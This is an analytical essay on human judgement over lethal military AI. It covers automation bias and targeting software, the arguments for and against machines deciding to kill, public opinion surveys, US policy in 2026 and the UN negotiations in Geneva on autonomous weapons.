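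Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt their system more, the Vincennes crew needed to believe what theirs showed. A rule that always gives people the final decision would not have made the airliner any safer. Software that blocked any shot at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved it, but an enemy pilot who learned of the rule could also climb and send a civilian code.

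The captain of the Vincennes did exercise judgement. He weighed what his crew told him, waited, and gave the order to fire. His decision was wrong because the crew's reports were false. The correct data had to pass through other people to reach him, so involving more people created more chances for error.

Two accidents cannot show which fault is more common. Inquiries study shots that killed the wrong people, but there may be no inquiry when a crew overrules a bad classification and does not fire on a friendly aircraft.

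### One pilot and several aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, with a pilot directing several of them from the cockpit. The pilot would have less attention to spare than an officer reviewing fifty files at a desk, because the pilot also has to fly, watch for missiles and talk to the rest of the formation.

How many aircraft one pilot can direct depends on how long each can fly without the pilot's attention. If each aircraft flies on its own for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the pilot can direct five, attending to the other four while the first flies on its own. This works only if the aircraft need attention at different times, and in combat they often will not. If a convoy scatters, four aircraft may each find a possible target within seconds and all need the pilot at once.

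If one pilot supervises four aircraft that find targets at the same time, and he must approve every attack, a one-minute check of each target means the last aircraft waits three minutes before he looks at its target, which may be gone by then. The force could instead let each aircraft attack unless he vetoes it within a minute. He then has time to check one target, and the other three attacks go ahead without anyone having checked the targets. Although the pilot is on the loop for all four attacks, he has exercised judgement about only one.

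Designers can ease this problem by having the uncrewed aircraft ask the pilot for fewer approvals. The aircraft could scout, jam radars or carry extra missiles for targets the pilot has already chosen. He could then direct several at once without having to approve killings they propose while he flies his own plane. Designers could also make an aircraft hold its fire when the pilot does not answer. Some targets would escape, and the temptation to change the setting would be greatest in a hard-fought battle, when he has the least time to examine each target.

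### What might help

Training is the most popular remedy and has some evidence behind it. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, though nobody has shown that their training was the cause. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that people with middling knowledge of AI defer to it most. If so, a one-day introduction to AI might leave an officer more trusting than before. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show how a course changes a person, but its result is a reason to test officers after the course instead of counting how many attended.

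Kahn thinks armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage these risks, since they control how their people train and work. But Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep AI users sharp, or even monitoring the effects on them, while the pressure to use the tools grew.

Forced delay requires people to form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, or hides the recommendation until they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both but did not test them. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people were planning healthy meals. Such measures may well work for strike decisions too, since the officer who has already noted "timber stakes?" can compare his note with the software's label. But delay is meant to reduce automation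 bias, and it makes a long queue longer. If each of the fifty proposals had to wait two minutes on the officer's screen, he could deal with only thirty an hour. Delay would help only if his commanders accepted fewer strikes or sent more officers.

Adding more explanation to the screen takes fewer resources, and in the Israeli experiment it closed the gap between software and human analysts. But a persuasive explanation does harm when the proposal is wrong. Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users verify the output themselves do better.

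An independent second source can remove errors before they reach the officer. In the earlier example, suppose that a separate check against land records and recent photographs removed half of the wrong proposals. The number that pass would fall from 4.5 to about 2.2 an hour, a far bigger gain than making the officer perfect. The benefit depends on the sources being independent. If both rely on the same phone record, they will be wrong together, and the officer will feel more certain because two systems agree.

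False proposals planted in the queue can show whether an officer is really checking, and they might also keep him alert. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The review of steadily accurate software gives some indirect support to the idea that this keeps people alert, since people who expect an error may keep looking for one. But measuring an officer's catch rate takes many tests. If he catches 16 out of 20 fakes, his estimated rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. The fakes also take up time he could have spent on real proposals, and the system must ensure that an approved fake never reaches a crew.

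These measures won't shorten the queue unless the second source removes much of it. Commanders could shorten it directly by raising the software's cut-off or limiting what it may propose. One suggestion from Shereshevsky's work with the law professor Yuval Shany is that strikes that rely on such software and would harm civilians be permitted only against high-value targets. He concedes that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by moving more of its forces in among civilians. If the limit cut the queue to six files an hour, the officer could spend ten minutes on each.

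## Whether lethal decisions need a human at all

Better checks and shorter queues are worthwhile only if a person should make the decision. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines may one day make it better than people do. Some of his opponents answer that the law requires a kind of weighing that machines cannot do. Others argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, however accurate the machine is. Many also raise the separate objection that nobody may be answerable for the killing.

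### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Arkin's case for machines runs roughly as follows.

1. Soldiers kill people they should not kill, partly because of fear, anger and fatigue.
2. A machine has none of these and could make fewer such mistakes.
3. The number of wrongful deaths is what matters in choosing who or what decides.
4. So if a machine makes fewer such mistakes, it should decide.

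Arkin is cautious about how soon autonomous unmanned systems might behave more ethically than soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* claims only that they could "potentially" do so. According to the summary of a later essay, Arkin (2014), it remains to be seen whether they can follow the law as well as soldiers do.

There is good evidence that soldiers make mistakes. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties.

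It is less clear that the causes Arkin has in mind explain an attack in Kunar province in May 2011. US soldiers at an observation post that had come under attack every day for a week saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge, near a spot from which the enemy had attacked before. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

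The soldiers may have been frightened, but fear is not necessary to explain the mistake. They relied on the location, the week's attacks and the shape of a sickle, and a machine with the same information could have reached the same conclusion. A machine has no life to protect, so a commander could tell it to wait for a clearer view, but waiting would have put the soldiers in this post at risk.

Better sensors don't guarantee fewer civilian casualties. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan that found drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, although people controlled both. CNA attributes this to a complicated chain of command and information that did not reach those who needed it, and notes that the result is specific to that period and setting. A machine that beats soldiers at recognising rifles on a test range could do worse in the field for similar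 reasons.

Showing that machines err less than soldiers would require comparing the two in the same kind of place, against the same kind of enemy and with the same information. Otherwise a weapon that only hunts submarines will look better than infantry in a town. The comparison should also use soldiers at their best. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations and caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. A machine might outperform the force before those changes but not after them. No comparison of this kind appears to be public.

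Showing that a machine wrongly opens fire less often than soldiers do would also take a lot of trials. If soldiers made that mistake in one encounter in 1,000, a machine with the same error rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a mistake. Testers would need about 3,000 clean encounters in a row to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, and they might have to start again whenever engineers retrained the software.

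Even then, a lower error rate per attack need not mean fewer deaths. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack but lets an army attack three times as often, wrongful attacks rise by half. *Crimes of Dispassion* revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's concern that handing human work to machines would make killing more dispassionate and lead to more violence. The paper warns of this effect without measuring it, but the warning exposes a gap in Arkin's argument, because removing emotion would remove the reluctance that prevents some killings along with the anger that leads to others.

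A fleet that runs the same software can also repeat one mistake everywhere. In an invented example, two forces, one of soldiers and one of machines, each make 1,000 attacks a day for 100 days. The soldiers get 2 per cent wrong, which is about 20 wrongful attacks a day and 2,000 in all. The machines make five wrongful attacks a day for 99 days. On the other day, farmers across the region put a new type of cover on their lorries, the software misidentifies the lorries as launchers, and 500 attacks go wrong. The machines make 995 wrongful attacks in all, about half as many as the soldiers, but more than half of them happen on one day.

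Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should still prefer the machines if these figures are known and reliable, but they rarely would be. A tester who watched the machines for a month would most likely see five mistakes a day and never learn about the lorry covers. An enemy could also look for such a fault and trigger it deliberately. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct it in every machine, while retraining a whole army would take longer.

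Human mistakes can also share a cause. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, US pilots heard a false report that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. Because of it, they made at least eight attacks there over about 20 minutes and killed at least ten US Marines. A software error can spread further, to every copy of the software, while a shared human error usually spreads only to the people who hear it.

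CNA suggests that if a fair comparison ever favoured machines, using them could count as a feasible precaution under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. A commander who insisted on a human decision would then have to justify the extra deaths.

### A Ranger officer's mistake in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes an order he gave in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst. His men had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

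Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and that software that flags contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome that day. But he objects that AI computes and does not judge. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context.

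Ramos's own story gives this conclusion little support, since he had the context and the experience and still made the wrong decision. But it doesn't support Arkin much either. Every report agreed, so a machine that relied on those reports would probably have fired too. Ramos needed a fact that contradicted them, such as the exact position of the other Rangers. Software could have supplied that fact and left the decision to him.

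This case shows that an experienced officer with air support and good communications can approve a wrong attack. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, or to separate the effect of twenty hours without rest from the effect of misleading reports. It also leaves out the occasions when an officer rightly held fire, which people seldom write about because nothing happened.

Paul Scharre, another former Ranger, was on a sniper team watching routes on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a farmer spotted the team. Someone then left the village and moved towards them, as Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"* recounts. In his book *Army of None*, Scharre explains that this was a girl of about five or six scouting for the Taliban, and that nobody suggested shooting her, although he believes the law would have allowed it. A machine ordered to attack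 enemy scouts might have shot her unless a programmer had accounted for children. This is a good example of what human judgement can add, but like Ramos's mistake it is a single case.

### Whether a commander can do the weighing beforehand

The legal argument rests on the rule of proportionality.

1. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
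2. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so comparing them takes evaluation and not calculation.
3. A machine can only calculate.
4. So a person has to make the comparison.

Armies sometimes set a number for how many civilian deaths they will accept in a strike, such as the alleged limit of 15 or 20 for one junior operative in Gaza. Such a limit doesn't show that civilian lives and military advantage can be measured in a common unit, because someone had to weigh one against the other to set it. Software that applies the limit cannot determine whether that judgement was right.

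The claim that machines can only calculate is weaker. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that AI relies on preset metrics where people use context. That is a fair description of a program that matches shapes to a target profile. But a language model can read a description of a tank beside a school and write a proportionality assessment that a military lawyer might accept. The model may be evaluating the case or imitating how people write about such cases, and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

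In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges such objections, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If compliance depends only on whether an attack was excessive, what went on inside the decision-maker, human or machine, may not matter. However, the proportionality rule concerns what an attacker expected beforehand, so a person or machine must have made a sound assessment in advance, and a good outcome by luck is not enough.

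Even if only a person can make a lethal decision, it's still unclear when they must make it. In a US Army War College Press monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. On this approach, a commander could weigh the decision herself in advance for a narrow setting and let the weapon act within it.

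This works well for a tank in an empty desert. If the commander has good reason to expect no civilians within several kilometres, she has no expected civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage, so she does not need a common unit for comparing them. She still has to limit the weapon's area and running time in case a family of herders arrives or the tank's crew surrenders.

Whether to strike a tank beside a school depends on how several facts combine. The building may hold 300 children on a weekday morning, nobody at night, or dozens of families who have fled the fighting. The tank may be out of fuel, or about to fire on a column of the commander's own troops. Waiting an hour might let it drive away from the children, or let it kill fifty soldiers. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, there are 1,024 combinations, and no commander can weigh each of them the night before.

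She could instead forbid the weapon to attack anything within 300 metres of a school. This blanket ban is lawful, and it is a human judgement that no tank there is worth the risk without a closer look. But enemy crews will learn to park beside schools, and the weapon must be able to recognise a school, which in wartime may be a barn with benches in it. If the force still wants to attack some of these tanks, a person has to decide on each one.

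So the legal argument is a reason for a person to do the weighing, but under that argument the person needs to decide close to the moment of attack only where the important facts are hard to foresee. This is true of much of the fighting in towns, but of far less of the fighting under water or against incoming missiles, where CNA expects weapons to meet few civilians or to tell targets apart more easily.

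### Whether a machine's decision wrongs the person it kills

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the late Christof Heyns, a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, developed the best-known versions of the argument from dignity. Volker Türk, the UN high commissioner for human rights, draws on the same idea when he warns that machines "cannot understand the value of human life", as Common Dreams reports.

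1. It is permissible to kill someone only if whoever decides on the killing can grasp what a life is.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. So a machine that decides to kill a person wrongs that person, even if the target is lawful.

Accuracy is no answer to this. A machine that never hit a civilian would still wrong every soldier it chose to kill.

The usual reply to the dignity argument is that a shell or a mine understands nothing either. The argument's defenders can easily answer the shell example, because a gunner decides to fire. The mine is harder to answer because nobody decided to kill the person who steps on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but Mako attributes the ban to the mines' inability to distinguish civilians from combatants. The law still permits anti-vehicle mines under certain conditions, although they understand no more about the driver. The ban therefore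 gives the dignity argument little support. Its defenders can consistently say that anti-vehicle mines wrong their victims too, but they would then be condemning weapons that armies have used for a century.

Artillery makes it harder to say what a human decision to kill requires, because an officer may shell a wood without knowing who is in it. If he only has to understand that people will die and have a good reason to accept this, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can meet the same condition. A stricter rule that he consider each victim would also rule out most artillery fire.

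Perhaps the important difference is selection. A shell fired into a wood doesn't choose among the people there, but a weapon with a target profile for fighters examines one person after another and picks out those who will die. A sniper does much the same, but the weapon can't see any of these people as a reason to stop. This is probably the most defensible version of the argument. It applies to weapons that select people and hardly at all to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

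Some soldiers do not use their capacity to understand what killing means, which is a problem for the view that lethal decisions need someone with that capacity. A sniper who thinks of the enemy as vermin may give his victim's life no thought, and it is unclear how the victim benefits from the sniper's unused ability to do so. According to Heller, some critics of autonomous weapons go further and require a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Yet a bomber crew flying far above an enemy with no air defences risks almost nothing, and few people would say that this alone wrongs those below.

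A numerical example makes the disagreement with Arkin clearer. Suppose soldiers guarding a road wrongly kill two people in every thousand who pass, and a machine would wrongly kill one. Someone who puts dignity first must be willing to accept the extra death that comes with using soldiers, or explain why not. Anyone unwilling to accept any extra deaths agrees with Arkin that the number of wrongful deaths decides the matter. Many people would probably accept some extra deaths to keep the decision human, but only up to a limit, and trial data cannot determine what that limit should be.

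### What people in nine countries think

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

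| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
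| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous lethal system had the lowest average rating in every country, but the average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the scale starts at 1.) Yet people in every country agreed, mostly strongly, that machines should never make lethal decisions alone. Some respondents may hold both views without noticing the conflict. Others may have thought of a "defence system" as something that shoots at attacking tanks, and might have rated a drone that hunts people much lower.

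General attitudes to AI predicted support for its military uses better than moral objections did. In a model combining all six uses, a rise of one standard deviation in the belief that AI benefits society was associated with 0.63 points more support. The same rise in principled opposition to lethal autonomy was associated with almost no change in support across the six uses, but with 0.17 points less support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses, perhaps because they expected adversaries to have military AI. Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it cannot show which attitudes cause which.

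The averages probably overstate support, because people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

Jungherr and colleagues measured whether people object on principle, not whether they would change their minds if machines killed fewer civilians. The results therefore don't show how many people would side with Arkin after seeing good data, and they could not show that he was right. Public attitudes may still have some legal weight, because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision for cases that no specific rule covers, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". But Americans give an autonomous weapon 4.31 out of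 7 and the principle against it 6.05, so it is hard to say what that conscience dictates.

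## Human control as a legal and military requirement

Governments, armies and campaigners mostly agree that people should keep some control over weapons that choose their own targets. They disagree about how much, and the dispute is often over a few words. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a draft from the UN talks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and many campaigners for "meaningful human control".

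### What each phrase requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by NDTV).

Almost every part of this is open to interpretation. The design only has to make judgement possible, so a weapon can comply even if the commander who launches it barely thinks. The "levels" may be low, and "the use of force" could mean a whole operation or the attack on one truck. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition. The US government defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that the right level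 differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon, and that judgement need not mean manual control. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship at sea needs less attention than a munition above a village. But the department that wants to use the weapon also decides which level is appropriate.

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, adds the word "control". According to the draft, people need to exercise judgement and control so that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. Control is therefore a means of ensuring compliance, and a weapon that could comply with little supervision would not need more.

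Unlike the US phrase, the draft also lists measures. It says states should limit the types of target, the area, the length of time and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning during the mission. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself. A commander can take nearly all of these steps before launch, so the draft in effect allows people to exercise judgement indirectly, before a system selects its target. The chair of the talks had earlier asked whether they could do so, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a Reaching Critical Will newsletter that follows the negotiations.

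The term "meaningful human control" puts the focus on whether a person knows enough for their role to matter, rather than just on whether they have one. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, treats users' understanding of how a system functions as a key component of such control. An operator who doesn't know what a drone tends to mistake for a launcher would lack meaningful control of it, even if they press the button to fire. No treaty defines the phrase, so two governments can endorse it and mean different things.

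In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the presence of a child in a farmhouse is a reason for the commander to hold fire, the system must hold fire when a child is there. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that they may rightly bear moral responsibility for those actions.

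Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack. A munition that breaks off its attack when it detects the child meets the first condition, so a weapon can be under meaningful human control in the two philosophers' sense while displacing human judgement about the particular target. The first condition also raises the question of whose reasons count. A commander may want to destroy the launcher almost regardless of the harm, while her government would rather spare the village.

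### One munition under three standards

Suppose a force sends a munition to search for launchers in a valley that civilians have left. The commander knows from tests how often it mistakes lorries for launchers. The munition has no radio link, but it destroys itself after an hour. It finds a launcher whose crew have climbed out with their hands up, and attacks. The next day, the force sends an identical munition over a road full of lorries.

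| Case | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Meaningful human control, by the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition in the empty valley | Passes | Probably passes | Fails tracking, passes tracing |
| Same munition over the busy road | Design passes | Fails | Fails tracking |
| Software ranks targets and an officer approves each in 20 seconds | Does not cover the software on its own | Does not cover it | Covers it, and it may well fail both |

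The munition meets the US standard when launched over the busy road because that standard mainly concerns design, and the design is the same in both places. The directive separately requires commanders to follow the law of war, which this launch would very likely violate. The UN draft applies to the launch itself, since it prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

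In the valley, the commander foresaw nearly everything the munition might hit. But the munition could not recognise the raised hands, and she would surely have held fire if she had seen them, so it did not respond to her reasons. The munition still meets the tracing condition, because she understood the weapon and chose to launch it. A shell can't respond to raised hands either, but it lands before her reasons have much time to change.

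### Software that only proposes targets

The UN draft applies to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A program like Lavender, which, according to the Israeli officers, produced names for people to approve, falls outside this definition.

An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may contribute no judgement, yet his approval takes the system outside the rules that call for judgement. Under the draft, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias, but only when they use weapons that meet the definition. Davidovic, who argues that AI agents cannot meet the UN standard, is therefore applying it to software that the expert group left out. The agents could fall under the definition if an army connected them to drones that attack without waiting for approval, because the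 combined system could then do all three tasks.

Directive 3000.09 also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including their built-in software that points out targets to an operator. A separate program such as Maven is not a weapon, so the directive's phrase does not apply to it. Its users must still follow the law of war and US targeting doctrine.

Of the three standards, only Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions clearly cover such programs, because they apply whether or not the system fires anything. An officer who doesn't know why a program gave a man a high score may not understand the program well enough to meet the tracing condition. The engineers may understand the score but not know that commanders treat it as grounds for a strike. However, nobody has turned the two conditions into a test that a weapons inspector could run.

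### US policy in 2026

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that gave officials 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The revised targeting manual followed in April. It describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, it also states that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any.

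A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the manual was describing a possible future. But the assurance goes further than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human in the loop, and it does not specify which decisions are critical.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the new version every year. There appears to have been no public report of an update by early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies.

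Trump's order gives some idea of what the update may contain. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and that people can control, but it doesn't mention human judgement. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A force could meet that definition by watching where its autonomous munitions struck and grounding the rest after a bad attack, which would prevent further harm but wouldn't protect the people already hit.

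Definitions are part of the difficulty. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more detail into law. Its June draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

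Supervision would be a demanding requirement because nobody can supervise a munition that searches for targets beyond radio range, where a force has most reason to want autonomy. Read strictly, the draft would rule out such a munition, although the same committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of this technology. The records might do more good than another phrase about judgement, because investigators could use them to learn what a weapon had mistaken for a launcher. The committee also wants a central register of failures and near misses. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress as a whole would have to approve all these rules.

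Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and that its mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers. The president can create the command himself, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Officers whose job is to field weapons quickly will probably press for quick reviews, which a vague standard may do little to prevent.

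### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied them for use on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 it refused to permit every lawful use, keeping restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. NDTV reports that the company also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. Amodei's argument would weaken if the models became more reliable, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence.

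The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a supplier dictate which lawful operations it could carry out. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who sets the limit on weapons, and less about what that limit should be. The Pentagon has a good case that an elected government should not need a company's permission during a war. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on.

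Limiting military AI to "lawful" uses excludes very little, because US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons and Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 himself. Anthropic also probably knew more than the Pentagon about how its models fail. Even so, a contract is a weak safeguard because it binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon signed agreements with eight AI companies in May.

### The text agreed in Geneva

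The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The expert group spent three years on its text under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the September agreement.

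According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would presumably count even if its crew normally approved each shot. The US military classifies a missile partly by how an operator uses it, so the same weapon could be autonomous under the group's definition and semi-autonomous under the US one. The chair also distinguished a group of targets the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class within which the weapon chooses. An order to attack "launchers" names a class, so it does not take a munition outside the definition.

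To reach consensus, the chair removed one paragraph from the text. He explains why in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the previous day. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the December draft, the group had told states not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

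States also interpreted the remaining text in their own ways, and they agreed on a requirement for human control without agreeing on whether it adds anything to the law. Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus on the understanding that the words on "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. (Turkey's phrase suggests that the adopted wording differs slightly from the draft's.) Yet Reaching Critical Will reports that in December the chair had moved the requirement from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons.

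### For and against a treaty

Support for a binding agreement grew during the year. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, and five reportedly voted against. Midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, where states had to decide what to do with the text, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

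Austria argued for a treaty at a meeting of the committee preparing that conference. It warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and argued that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urges states to act before these weapons become established in military practice. The UN human rights office fears that they will also reach armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Rules on manufacture and transfer would address that fear best, so the missing paragraph is a real loss.

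The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to go beyond the group's text. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as when fighters use it as a base, and a target profile can hardly capture those circumstances.

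Russia opposes new restrictions. It told the same committee that humanitarian law already applies in full, and that autonomous weapons may reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose its own form. Turkey does not want the text to hinder legitimate research and industry or to force states to share source code and training data.

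Russia is right that an unlawful attack does not become lawful because a machine selected the target. But existing law does not specify how well a commander must know a weapon's error rate or how long she may let it search for targets, and common rules could help settle such questions. The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm may be true but is unproven. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. That is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but the expert group did not propose such a ban. Leaving the form of control to each state is harder to defend, because other states would have no agreed standard for judging whether Russia exercised any control over its weapons.

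A more practical objection is that a treaty without the main military powers would mainly restrain countries that have few of these weapons. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The ban still changed what many armies bought and used, although several European states have recently decided to leave it. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty may eventually face the same choice between a strict treaty with fewer members and a weak one with more.

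Britain and China both want to keep the work inside the CCW. Britain told the committee that the next mandate should command broad support, and China said states should agree on it by consensus. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is a weaker term than "control", because an officer who signs an approval without reading it is still involved. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China proposed banning weapons with a set of features that included no human control at any stage and no way of stopping the weapon, so a weapon with a working off switch would apparently fall outside the ban.

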